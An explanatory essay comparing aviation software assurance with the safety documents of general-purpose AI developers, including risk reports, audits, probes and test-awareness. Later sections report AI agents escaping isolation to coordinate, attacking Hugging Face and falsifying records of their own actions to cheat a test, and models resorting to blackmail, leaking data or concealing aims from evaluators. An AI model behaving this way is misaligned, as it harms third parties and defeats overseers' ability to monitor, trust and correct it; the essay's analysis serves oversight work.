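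The three properties let engineers connect a technical result, such as an error rate at night, to a hazard, such as leaving the runway. Paul and colleagues leave the developers of each system to choose and supply the evidence for each premise. They also list open research questions, including how to define an abnormal image so that a filter can block it, how to test whether data are representative, how to estimate a network's probability of failure and how to detect its failures during operation. A level A claim would need answers to most of these questions.

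### Would three networks fail together?

Paul and colleagues added the second and third cameras because a single unit can't detect its own errors. Their flight management system must signal a failure when the estimates from all three units disagree for ten cycles in a row.

This alarm catches some errors, but it doesn't sound if all three networks make the same mistake, because they still agree. Read literally, the requirement also doesn't trigger the alarm if two networks make the same mistake and the third is right, and a majority vote would then choose the wrong answer. The ten-cycle delay could also matter. It lasts half a second at 20 cycles a second, but at one cycle a second, the rate at which the simulator recorded the training images, an aircraft rolling at 30 metres per second would cover 300 metres before the alarm.

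An alarm also doesn't steer the aircraft. If the flight management system responds by ignoring the networks, it replaces wrong steering with no steering, and the hazard assessment rates both as catastrophic. A pilot could take over, but one of the study's two scenarios has no human to do so and therefore needs another way to steer.

How often the networks would fail together depends on what they share. Placing the cameras in different positions helps when dirt covers one lens or the sun shines directly into it. But networks trained on similar images, simplified in the same way, are likely to have the same weaknesses, and darkness affects all three cameras.

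A shared weak spot makes simultaneous failures more likely even if the networks have nothing else in common. Suppose each of three networks makes a dangerous error on 1% of night landings and never by day, and that one landing in ten is at night. Each network then fails on 0.1% of landings overall. An engineer who treats the failures as independent would calculate the chance that at least two fail together as about 3 × 0.001², or 3 in a million. But all the failures happen at night, so the real figure is about 0.1 × 3 × 0.01², or 30 in a million. That is ten times higher, even assuming that the networks fail independently of each other on night landings.

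Engineers could count joint errors by running three networks on images that three cameras took at the same moments. The study's images come only from the right wing, so engineers can't use them for this test. As with separately written programs, the test could reveal that joint failures are frequent but couldn't show that they are rare enough for level A.

### A development process for data

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has spent several years adapting the development process itself. It worked with Daedalean, a Swiss company that develops flight control software, on systems that guide landings and detect other aircraft by camera. Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues (2024), in *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II*, describe the resulting "W-shaped" process. Engineers often draw ordinary development as a V, which runs down from requirements to code and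 back up through tests. The W adds a second dip for data and training. For a runway network, the steps would be roughly these:

1. Engineers decide what the network must achieve and where, for instance an error below two metres on 99.9% of images, on dry runways in daylight.
2. They collect and label images and divide them into sets for training, validation and testing.
3. They choose which designs to try, how to measure success and which computers to train on.
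4. They train candidate networks and use the validation images to pick the best.
5. They evaluate the chosen network on the test images, which have played no part so far, and pass the failures they find to the safety engineers.
6. They convert the network to run on the aircraft's computer.
7. They check the converted version for accuracy, speed and use of memory.
8. An independent check confirms that the data met the requirements and that the team used them properly throughout.

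After that, the complete system goes through the usual tests against its requirements.

Keeping the test images out of step 4 matters because an inadequate network can pass by luck. If such a network has a 5% chance of passing and the team tries 20 of them on the same images, the chance that at least one passes is about 64%, assuming independent results. Cima and colleagues allow a team to evaluate several networks on the test images, but only under careful control.

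Step 7 is necessary because the network on the aircraft isn't quite the one the researchers trained. The aircraft's computer usually differs from the development computer, and engineers may simplify the network to fit it. Paul and colleagues add that the aircraft must prepare its images exactly as the developers did, or properties established on the ground may not hold in flight.

Cima and colleagues also want the system to monitor its inputs in flight. A good test result supports predictions about new images only if those images resemble the ones in the test. This approach therefore depends heavily on recognising unfamiliar images, which Paul and colleagues list as one of the unsolved problems.

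The W-shaped process improves on training a network until it seems good enough, because it produces identified versions, separate test data and a record of where the network fails. But its steps, like DO-178C's objectives, don't come with a measured failure rate. Conventional flight software makes up for this with decades of service, which learned components don't yet have.

### Where the rules stand

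None of this is a finished set of rules yet. EASA published its first proposal, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025, partly to bring aviation into line with the EU's AI Act. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported in September 2026 that the public comment period had closed in March and that EASA had not yet responded to the comments. A second proposal will apply the general requirements to particular areas of aviation.

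The first proposal covers AI that assists people or works with them. In a paper for a conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) calls these Levels 1 and 2, and reserves Level 3 for automation with little or no human intervention. These levels describe the human's role and are separate from assurance levels A to E. The runway system without a pilot would be Level 3. EASA first covered that level in a June 2026 draft of its technical guidance, and took comments until 12 August (EASA, 2026).

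European and American industry committees are jointly writing a standard for machine learning in aircraft, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. In August 2025, slides by SAE International and EUROCAE (2025), the two organisations behind it, gave a publication target of June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page now lists the standard as a draft with a target of 31 December 2026. Supporting information should follow in mid-2027, along with an analysis of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error.

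The FAA has taken a different approach, preferring to learn from individual projects before writing general rules, according to Autonomy Global's *Certifying the Future*. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *FAA lays out 'roadmap' for AI safety in aircraft* describes the 31-page roadmap the agency published in 2024. On 28 September 2026, the FAA's certification service had no draft policy of any kind open for comment. The GE study carries a notice that it isn't FAA policy.

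Working case by case lets the FAA avoid setting fixed requirements for a technology that is changing quickly. But it also means that neither a developer nor anyone who wants to criticize an approval can look up what evidence would be enough for a level A network.

### What can anyone prove about a neural network?

A mathematical proof could in principle replace much of this evidence. The first well-known example involved ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for drones. Its designers compressed a huge table of advice into 45 small neural networks with 300 ReLU units each. Each network receives five numbers, such as the distance and speed of the other aircraft, and selects one of five pieces of advice, from "clear of conflict" to a strong turn.

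In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues at Stanford proved that 42 of these networks never choose "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is between 1,500 and 1,800 feet away, almost straight ahead and approaching fast. The proof covers every combination of distance, angle and speed in those ranges.

For any fixed choice of which ReLU units are on and off, a network is a linear formula that a program can check easily. But 300 units have about 2 × 10⁹⁰ on/off combinations, so verification tools have to rule out most of them in bulk. They calculate the range of values each unit could take, and split the problem into cases only where those ranges are too wide to settle it.

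A network with two units can show the method. Its input *x* lies between −1 and 1. One unit computes *a* = max(0, *x*), the other computes *b* = max(0, −*x*), and the output is *a* + *b*. The aim is to prove that the output never exceeds 1.5. Since *a* and *b* can each be as large as 1, the tool first estimates that the output could reach 2, which is too high to prove this. It then splits the problem at zero. If *x* is zero or more, *b* is zero and the output is at most 1. If *x* is negative, *a* is zero and the output is at most 1. The two cases cover every input, which completes the proof.

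Tools that work on this principle now attempt much bigger networks. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on a contest in July 2026, which a tool called α,β-CROWN won. Tools received 10 points for each correct proof or valid counterexample and lost 150 for each wrong answer. One benchmark used VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million adjustable numbers, about 60,000 times as many as the runway network. The tools did not necessarily solve every problem about VGG-16.

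The claims about such large networks are narrow. A typical claim is that the classifier's label for a single photograph stays the same if each pixel changes by no more than a tiny amount. For VGG-16, some problems allowed one pixel to change, and others allowed changes to all 150,528 numbers in the image. Another benchmark used vision transformers, a newer type of network, cut down to two or three layers to make verification feasible. These networks classified only about 60% of ordinary test images correctly. The permitted change was one part in 255, the smallest step in brightness that a standard digital image can record.

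This property, called local robustness, does not guarantee a correct answer. A runway network could place the aircraft five metres too far left for every slightly altered copy of the image and still pass. The property also does not cover most of the changes that occur at an airport. Rain, a new coat of paint or a few metres of movement along the runway can change many pixels by much more than one step.

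To prove that a network correctly recognises an aircraft's position on a runway, somebody would have to define, in pixels, every image that shows the aircraft two metres left of the centre line. A program that could apply such a definition would already do the network's job. ACAS Xu did not have this problem because its inputs were distances, angles and speeds, so the engineers could define a dangerous situation with a few inequalities. The benchmark that Collins Aerospace contributed to the 2026 contest also has properties that are easy to state. Its networks estimate the remaining life of aircraft parts from sensor readings, and the properties include that the estimate stays within a stated range for given readings.

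Another benchmark in the contest offers a partial solution for systems that use cameras. Its controller keeps an aircraft on a taxiway. The designers joined this controller to a second network that generates pictures of the taxiway from the aircraft's position and heading, plus two numbers that represent changes in the surroundings. The combined network takes four meaningful numbers as input instead of thousands of pixels, so a tool can try to prove that its output stays close to a simple formula across a range of positions. But any proof covers only pictures that the generator can produce, which may not include a wet taxiway with reflected lights.

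Rounding can also cause problems, because many tools treat arithmetic as exact while a real network rounds its numbers. Ladner and colleagues changed how they check counterexamples in 2026 for this reason, but they note that borderline cases can still give different results on different computers.

### Assure the network or limit what depends on it?

Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish two strategies and favor the second. Developers who follow the "trustworthy" approach try to justify confidence in the learned component itself, through better data, testing, explanation and proof. Those who follow the "dependability" approach assume that nobody can understand the component well enough for critical use, so they design the rest of the system to prevent harm when the component is wrong.

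There is a good case for assuring the network itself. Some functions, such as recognising objects in ordinary traffic, have no simple guard. For small networks with meaningful inputs, engineers can produce stronger proofs than DO-178C requires for ordinary code. Learning from data might also avoid some mistakes in written requirements. A network trained on enough real landings might have coped with the Warsaw landing, but only if the data included something like it.

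Some engineers think the distinction between neural networks and other software is exaggerated. Autonomy Global quotes one as saying, "The pilot doesn't care whether it's a neural network or conventional software", as long as it works and gives a warning when it fails. That is sensible for functions where testing can show that the software meets the required failure rate, but testing can't show this at level A.

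If developers can't estimate a network's probability of failure, they can't show that it meets the limit of 10⁻⁹ per hour. This is an argument for depending less on the network, since with a good guard the network doesn't have to meet that limit. On a runway, the guard could be a conventional program that uses satellite navigation and only has to keep the aircraft on the runway.

Suppose, with invented but plausible numbers, that the runway is 45 metres wide, so its edge is 22.5 metres from the centre line, and that the wheels reach 4 metres to either side of the aircraft's middle. The satellite position may be wrong by 5 metres. An aircraft rolling at 30 metres per second with its nose 5 degrees off line drifts sideways at 2.6 metres per second, or about 5 metres in the two seconds the guard needs to correct it. The guard therefore has to take over when it measures the aircraft as 8 metres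 from the centre line, and until then the network can be wrong without causing an accident.

But a guard that relies on satellites doesn't help where someone is jamming the signal, which is one of the places where a camera would be most valuable. The choice between the strategies therefore depends on whether an independent check exists for the function. Where one exists, the two strategies work well together. The W-shaped process and a few thousand representative test landings could support the claim that a network gives the autopilot misleading information on at most one landing in 1,000. That falls far short of level A but is reasonable for a component with a good guard. EASA's paper similarly proposes matching the amount of assurance to how much people rely on the AI.

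Where no independent check exists, the evidence so far doesn't justify giving a network level A responsibility for every landing, but designers can still restrict when it acts. Suppose both pilots become unable to land on one flight in ten million, and the network then fails on one landing in 1,000. The chance of such an accident is 10⁻⁷ × 10⁻³, or one in ten billion flights, provided that whatever disabled the pilots doesn't also make the network more likely to fail. Without the network, nearly all of those emergencies might end in a crash. The level A task is then to ensure that the system never takes control from pilots who are able to land, and engineers can assign this to conventional software with written requirements.

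## What do the safety documents of general-purpose AI developers establish?

The runway network performs one task on one kind of aircraft, so engineers can list the ways it could cause an accident. Nobody can do the same for a general-purpose AI model, which answers medical questions, writes software and operates other programs, often for customers whose plans its developer doesn't know. Outsiders who want to know whether such a model is safe depend largely on the system cards, risk reports and safety frameworks that its developer publishes.

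### Taking one risk report apart

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, is broader than a system card. It covers several models, some unreleased, and presents much of its reasoning as numbered claims. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), it is 186 pages long. Readers can check some of its statements much more fully than others.

Some statements are rules for the company's own conduct. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, and the report describes a change to it. Cotra (2026) summarises the current rule in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Anthropic reaches the threshold when it observes or expects improvement in its models' abilities at twice the fastest pace sustained before AI contributed much to the research, provided that AI is a plausible cause. The rule is a statement of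 intention, and readers can check whether Anthropic keeps to it only once somebody has published the pace of improvement.

Anthropic reported that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor ..." (quoted in Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). It calculated this from internal data, so nobody outside the company could repeat the calculation.

ai.rud.is reports that Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in one of its classifiers, the programs that screen a model's conversations for dangerous content. Nobody had noticed the gap earlier, and the company raised its rating of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons. Readers can't inspect the classifier, but this result is easier to believe because a company has little reason to invent a failure that counts against it. Anyone who relied on a description of that safeguard during those eleven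 months could have been misled, even if Anthropic wrote it honestly.

Outside results are scarcer. One section is titled "Claude's review of this risk assessment". Claude may catch mistakes, but it is Anthropic's own model, not an outside reviewer. For outside review, a reader has to turn to separate reviews by METR, a Californian non-profit that evaluates AI models. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) state in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and that their review is relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, but cut nothing. The review checks Anthropic's reasoning but includes no new tests of the models.

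The reasoning is the only part that readers can examine without any access. Anthropic claims that "unknown severe pervasive misalignment is very unlikely", where misalignment means that a model pursues aims its developer doesn't want. It supports this with four smaller claims. It considers such misalignment unlikely given its experience with earlier models and, separately, given its tests of the current ones. It considers it only "somewhat unlikely" given its experiments with training processes designed to go wrong and, separately, given how it trained the current models. Each of the four claims is weaker than "very unlikely", so the conclusion depends on how they combine.

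Suppose, with invented numbers, that "unlikely" means 20% and "somewhat unlikely" means 35%, each starting from even odds. As odds, these are 0.25 and about 0.54. If the four pieces of evidence are independent, the odds multiply:

0.25 × 0.25 × 0.54 × 0.54 ≈ 0.018

That is a little under 2%, which most people would call very unlikely. But if all four rest on the same observation, that nobody has caught such a model, each adds almost nothing to the others and the figure stays near 20%. Three flight computers that share a fault have the same problem. Some overlap seems likely, since people judged the earlier models partly by testing them too.

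Anthropic also considers what would happen if this claim were wrong, and calls it "somewhat likely" that its safeguards would mitigate a catastrophe from such a model. If that means 60%, the safeguards leave 40% of the danger in place. The engineers of the seL4 helicopter didn't need to trust the camera's software because they had strong evidence for the barrier around it. Anthropic's case against this particular danger instead relies mostly on a judgement about the model itself.

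### What the documents leave out

Most developers publish much less than this. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) checked 100 model cards for standard categories of information and found that technical categories appeared in over 90% of them, while safety-critical ones often appeared in fewer than half. These counts don't measure the quality of the information, so actual disclosure may be worse.

*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* reports that the safety section of a model card, when there is one, often warns that the model "may generate harmful content" without explaining how the model was tested, what went wrong in the tests or which kinds of attack weaken its safeguards. A model's popularity explained less than 1% of the variation in how fully it was documented, and the identity of the developer mattered much more. Many open models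 also derive from other models, and their users often can't tell where each safety behaviour came from.

Some products have no card. *Preventing AI-Generated CSAM Necessitates New Approaches to AI Safety* (2026), a paper on sexual abuse images of children, checked the public documents for 14 widely used image and video generators. Only OpenAI's cards for its Sora models had sections on child safety. Midjourney, Grok Imagine, Pika and Luma had no public card. The paper adds that a developer may have safeguards it doesn't document. But a parent or a regulator can't distinguish a developer with excellent undocumented filters from one with no filters.

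Researchers who read only the model cards can also overestimate how much is missing. *ES-Trace* (2026) checked 26 models that write code against 20 points about ethical sourcing, such as the emissions from training. It found no evidence in the model cards for 55% of the combinations of model and point. The figure fell to 34% when the search included technical papers, dataset cards and other documents. More than a third of the apparent omissions were therefore documented elsewhere, although a buyer who has only the card would still lack that information. The study doesn't cover safety testing, but reading only the cards could easily exaggerate the omissions there too.

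Sidhpurwala and colleagues found that most system cards, despite the name, concentrate on the model. They report that the cards leave out who can log in, how the product isolates the model from other programs, whether the product's software is up to date, what it logs and how many requests it accepts. For an engineer, this is the most important omission, because these parts of the system could contain the damage when the model does something wrong.

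### Which system, and which hazards?

Bloomfield and Rushby made a related criticism of safety frameworks in 2024. Hazard analysis depends on knowing a system's surroundings. The developer of a general-purpose model doesn't know them, so the people who build products on the model have to do the analysis. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest asking which general claims about a model would be most useful to those people, but they don't answer the question.

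They also thought that the frameworks considered too few hazards. The commitments AI companies made at a summit in Seoul in 2024 concentrate on malicious users of very capable future systems. But much harm can happen without malice. A model can make ordinary mistakes in an ordinary product, and a faulty update can reach every customer at once. People can lose their jobs to systems that are only adequate, or do their own jobs worse because the systems are inadequate.

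Their third complaint was that the frameworks they examined relied on two remedies: red teaming, in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour, and fine-tuning, which is further training to remove it. None mentioned guards or several different layers of protection. With fine-tuning, the safety of the whole system still depends on the component that has just misbehaved. Even a research programme they preferred, which aims at mathematical guarantees for AI, covered only three of the eight steps in their account of safety engineering. It left out hazard analysis and the check that the requirements are right, the steps where aviation's worst failures have occurred.

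The complaint about remedies is now out of date. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes sandboxes that confine models during research, monitoring of their behaviour and safeguards that block certain actions. Anthropic's August report has a long appendix on similar measures, including reviews of the code that its models write. Neither description shows how well the measures work, but both companies now plan for the possibility that their models will misbehave.

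Developers have also partly answered the question of which system they mean. When a model works on a company's own computers, the company knows the network, users and permissions, so it can analyse hazards much as an aircraft maker does. Anthropic argues at length about this internal use. For customers' use, it mainly claims that catastrophic harm from misalignment is less likely than in internal use and "somewhat likely" to be mitigated. Bloomfield and Rushby's criticism still applies to customers' use, because a hospital and a bank have different hazards and Anthropic can't analyse either in its report.

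The scope of a safety document can also leave gaps within a company. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers models that the company has released and, "in some cases", models it uses internally, for risks that arise when a model gets around oversight. It isn't obvious that this includes a model still in testing.

### A safety case for a training run

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. Ideally these would be full safety cases, but OpenAI calls that an "aspirational north star". It doubts that anyone can yet make safety cases as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of ability brings complexity that nobody designed.

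卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, describes OpenAI's guidelines for safe AI training. Under the guidelines, a safety case should cover the training, the sandbox around the model and the monitoring. Developers should fix exercises in which a model can score highly by cheating, and keep tamper-proof records of the model's actions. If an urgent alarm goes unanswered past a set time, the training run should pause automatically.

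Someone else at the company then writes a dissent report on any flaws in the argument, with a separate estimate of the risk, and the training team has to reply. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, review the result, and any one of them can stop the run. If a newly discovered problem, such as a security flaw, undermines the safety case, the company should be ready to pause every affected run at once.

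Several of these rules deal with failures that earlier accidents exposed. The dissent report resembles the counter-arguments that Bloomfield and Rushby recommend, and Boeing might have caught its outdated analysis of MCAS if it had followed a rule like the one about new problems. But the person who writes the dissent report works for the same company, and the guidelines are intentions that OpenAI said it was still putting into practice.

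*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives some support to OpenAI's caution. A traditional safety case assumes a stable design with known ways of failing, but developers discover many of a model's abilities only after training it. There is often no agreed right answer to test against, so developers argue that a model is no worse than some existing system that nobody certified. A company that builds on another firm's model may also find its safety case out of date because the model changed without notice.

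These difficulties apply much less to the equipment around the model than to the model itself. An automatic pause is conventional software with a clear requirement, and OpenAI could trigger false alarms thousands of times and publish how often the run stopped. The same goes for tamper-proof records. A developer that can't assure its model to aviation's standard could still get much closer to that standard for this equipment.

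### Can a test show that a hidden aim is absent?

Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, argue that tests can't supply the evidence needed for the most serious claims about AI models. A model that translates a Greek letter correctly can translate Greek, but one that shows no sign of a hidden aim may have none or may be concealing one, and the test results would be the same either way.

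They call a safety claim "fragile" if an independent party can't reproduce the check, or if the evidence is the wrong kind to support the claim. A fragile claim may still be true. They also accept that tests are often good enough for narrower claims, such as a limit on demographic bias.

One review of what governments expect covered 21 instruments: 17 laws, guidelines and agreements from 13 jurisdictions, and four others for comparison, including a vetoed Californian bill and companies' voluntary frameworks. For each instrument, it compared the level of access implicitly needed to produce the accepted evidence with the level outside evaluators can normally get. The scale has five levels. At the lowest, "behavioural", an evaluator can only use the model and observe its answers. "Outside-the-box" access adds documents about how the developer built and tested the model. "Grey-box" access gives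 a partial view of the model's internals, and "white-box" access gives a full one. The highest level, "state-embedded", goes beyond white-box access.

Where the second level falls short of the first, there is what they call an audit gap. They rate an instrument green if there is no gap, amber if special access agreements could close it, and red if closing it would take access that evaluators don't have on any scale. They discuss seven instruments in detail:

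| Instrument | Access that its evidence assumes | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | behavioural, documents | amber |
| California's SB 53 | behavioural, documents | red |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | behavioural, documents | amber |
| India's AI Governance Guidelines | behavioural, documents | amber |
| Singapore's AI Verify | behavioural | green and amber |
| Council of Europe AI Convention | behavioural | amber |
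| OECD Recommendation on AI (2019) | behavioural | amber |

The ratings don't follow from the rule as stated. Outside evaluators can already run behavioural tests, so the Council of Europe's convention ought to be green. The EU and California have the same entry for access but different colours. Seth and Sankarapu seem to have rated both the evidence that each instrument accepts and what it would take to verify the underlying claims. That is sensible, but it involves more judgement than a reader would expect from the scale. They acknowledge that the coding is partly a judgement and report that plausible changes to it don't alter the overall result. The review is best read as a well-informed opinion about 21 texts, and their case against behavioural tests doesn't depend on its ratings.

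Bloomfield and Rushby weigh evidence by the ratio of its probability if a claim is true to its probability if the claim is false. Passing every test might be offered as evidence that a model has no hidden aim. If a model with a hidden aim would be just as likely to pass, the ratio is 1 and the result doesn't support the claim, however many tests there were.

This extreme case assumes that the model conceals its aim perfectly. A model that revealed its aim at random in one test out of 1,000 would have about a 5% chance of passing 3,000 tests. The ratio would then be about 20, and a clean run would be useful evidence, so "cannot verify" is too strong for clumsy concealment. But this calculation assumes that the model is equally likely to reveal its aim in every test. If it can recognise every test and behaves well whenever it does, running more tests will not reveal its aim.

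### When models recognise the test

AI models can sometimes detect that they are being tested, as the software in Volkswagen's cars did to pass in the laboratory. Seth and Sankarapu cite experiments in which models from several developers were given goals that conflicted with their situation. Some resorted to blackmail or leaked data, and models distinguished tests from real use. OpenAI's guidelines call for developers to track whether a model notices that it is in a test and changes its behaviour. In its August report, Anthropic lists as a limitation that this awareness "may be more prevalent than we believe".

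Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a monitor can check this reasoning for signs that a model has recognised a test or is planning something it shouldn't. But the reasoning is also an output, and a model that leaves an aim out of it produces the same record as a model without that aim. Seth and Sankarapu's argument therefore applies to written reasoning too.

### Evidence from inside the model

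Investigators can also examine the numbers that a model computes while producing an answer. A linear probe is a simple formula, trained on examples, that uses some of these numbers to estimate, for instance, whether the model is being deceptive. Seth and Sankarapu cite a study in which probes caught 95 to 99% of deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. In another study, a probe showed that a model's intention to refuse a request dropped sharply partway through its reasoning, which nobody could have seen from the answer alone.

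A false-alarm rate of 1% is too high to detect rare deception by counting flags. Suppose a model gives a million answers and deceives in one out of every 10,000. The probe flags up to 99 of the 100 deceptive answers, along with about 10,000 honest ones. An entirely honest model would also produce about 10,000 flags, and that number would often vary by 100 in either direction by chance. The total therefore doesn't show whether a model deceives, and somebody has to examine the flagged answers one by one.

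Probes also learn from known examples of deception, and a hidden aim that nobody has thought of may not resemble them. More ambitious methods try to translate a model's internal numbers into concepts that people understand. This is difficult because a model can represent more concepts than it has units, so a single unit helps represent several. Sparse autoencoders, a leading method for separating the concepts, did worse than simple probes on practical tasks in several studies that Seth and Sankarapu cite, and one study found that they did not beat random baselines.

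The best evidence in favour comes from an exercise in which teams tried to uncover a model's hidden objective. Teams with tools for examining the model's internals and access to the data did much better than a team with neither, but the comparison doesn't show how much each helped. Outside evaluators rarely get the access that the successful teams had.

Seth and Sankarapu therefore propose modest changes. Developers already have agreements that let some evaluators test models before release. These agreements could also cover probes, comparisons of a model before and after training, and activation patching, in which investigators copy internal numbers from one run into another to see whether the answer changes. They also think laws should limit how much weight behavioural tests can be given. They don't claim that these changes would prove that a model has no hidden aim, because they consider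 the methods too immature to be sufficient on their own.

A developer can avoid part of the problem by confining the model so well that it couldn't do much damage even if it had a hidden aim. The developer then needs evidence that the confinement works. This is easier to test than whether the model has a hidden aim, but the evidence can still be wrong.

### 1,200 agents that were meant to be isolated

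In July 2026 OpenAI ran tens of thousands of AI agents on a test of hacking skills. The company meant to isolate them from one another, but some found a way to communicate and then attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI described the incident in a conference talk and a report. It also gave access to three outside researchers from AI safety organisations, two from METR and one from Redwood Research.

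METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had used an unsanctioned message board, exchanging over 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Simon Willison, a software developer who had followed the company's own account closely, called the number of agents the biggest revelation. The isolation had failed as a design, since bad luck could explain one stray agent but not 1,200. The agents were also achieving things together that none could have achieved alone.

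The investigation also found that records of behaviour can be unreliable, because some agents had tried to falsify the records of their own actions. METR found false entries in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, all of them small in scale. Many of the agents had been given tasks that were impossible by mistake, and they seem to have carried out the attack to learn how the test was scored so that they could cheat.

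METR's researchers planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six. After they pointed out that their data were incomplete, OpenAI invited them back and supplied a fuller set. They had about 1,300 extremely long transcripts, so they left much of the reading to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. Their remit did not include earlier incidents or the company's plans for repairs, and OpenAI could redact confidential information. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth roughly $400,000.

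METR also depends on good relations with the companies and didn't want to discourage them from inviting outsiders in again. It is unusually frank that this affected some of its decisions about drafting and redaction, though it stands by its conclusions. An air accident investigator with legal powers wouldn't have to protect its access in this way.

OpenAI responded before METR's report came out. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026), on 18 August it announced tighter sandboxes, network access and permissions, and paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it strengthened its safeguards. The guidelines on safety cases followed in September.

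### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic rated the danger from AI that automates research as very low. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the report did not adequately support this rating.

METR had much better access for the August report. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes a team equivalent to about two and a half full-time people that worked at Anthropic for over eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews, and studied internal data on test scores, computing power and staff.

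They could also read the private version of the report. Brinsa writes that Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below 2, and that the company thought this was more likely too high than too low. But Anthropic added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. The published statement, "not yet by a factor of 2", was accurate as a central estimate but omitted how close the estimate was to the threshold and that the company couldn't rule out having crossed it.

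In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's models as of mid-July was low. But METR also considers it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, which would leave a smaller margin than the company's report implied.

METR's best estimate was that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice the earlier rate on well-specified tasks, although it wouldn't have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. Its main measure, an index of test scores, gave 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other choices in the analysis gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is meaningless given this uncertainty. The choice of models matters more. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI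 in 2027* that the system card for one of Anthropic's Haiku models gave a figure of about 1.7, and that adding recent internal models raised it to about 1.9. Outsiders could not have added those models without Anthropic's help.

Readers still have to take a good deal on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, with the stated aim of removing "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This is a reasonable aim, since publishing such information could add to the danger the report examines. METR was free to disclose where redactions affected its findings, so readers know roughly what is missing. But they can't check the central judgement and have to trust METR, which is better than having to trust Anthropic because METR doesn't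 sell the models.

By early November Anthropic had changed its public position. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, reports that the company wrote in its securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Based on METR's public report and Anthropic's policy, she thought the company had already crossed it.

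## How can records of behaviour be made reliable and kept up to date?

METR could examine OpenAI's and Anthropic's records only because both companies chose to give it access. In aviation, regulators require airliners to carry recorders, airlines to report failures and operators to make repairs, so evidence about an aircraft accumulates for as long as it flies.

### After an aircraft is approved

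A modern airliner's flight data recorder stores dozens of measurements, such as speed, altitude and the positions of the controls, from at least the last 25 hours. A second recorder stores cockpit sound. Manufacturers build both to survive an hour in a fire at 1,100°C. Investigators relied on the data recorders to reconstruct MCAS's movements on the two accident flights.

US airlines must immediately notify the NTSB of accidents and of certain incidents in which nobody was hurt, such as a flight control malfunction. Pilots can also report their own mistakes in confidence to NASA, rather than directly to the agency that could punish them.

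When the FAA finds a dangerous defect, it can issue an airworthiness directive, a legally binding order to inspect, repair or restrict every aircraft of a type. In 2015 it ordered operators of the Boeing 787 to switch off the aircraft's electrical power at regular intervals, because a software counter in the generator control units would overflow after 248 days of continuous power. If the four main units had been started at the same time, they would all shut down at once and the aircraft would lose its main electrical supply. The period matches a counter that advances 100 times a second and overflows at 2³¹, which takes 248.6 days. Ordinary test flights are too short to expose the fault.

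Peter Bishop's statistical model, from *Does Software Have to Be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?* (2013), helps to explain why this work improves safety so much. Suppose a program has *N* faults, and each failure leads to a successful repair with probability *r*. A fault then causes at most 1/*r* failures on average before somebody removes it. If a failure causes an accident with probability *a*, the expected number of accidents over the life of the fleet is at most

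*N* · *a* / *r*

If faults are repaired after they cause failures, the expected number of accidents has a limit that doesn't depend on how many hours the fleet flies. Without repairs, the expected number keeps growing. Suppose there are ten faults, one failure in 20 causes an accident, and half of all failures lead to a successful repair. The limit is then one accident. If crews report so few failures that only one in ten leads to a successful repair, the limit rises to five.

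This simplified version ignores flights made while engineers work on a repair. If a fault causes one failure per million hours and the fleet flies a million hours before the repair is ready, operators should expect one more failure. After the Lion Air crash, the FAA estimated that the 737 MAX could have about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime without a correction, but it let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software.

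The value of *r* depends heavily on what people write down. On the flight before the Lion Air crash, the crew landed the aircraft safely and reported some of the warnings they had seen. According to the Indonesian investigators, the crew's entry in the maintenance log left out the continuous stick shaker and the runaway stabiliser procedure they had used, so neither the mechanics nor the next crew could learn about these from the log.

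### Measuring assumptions before an accident

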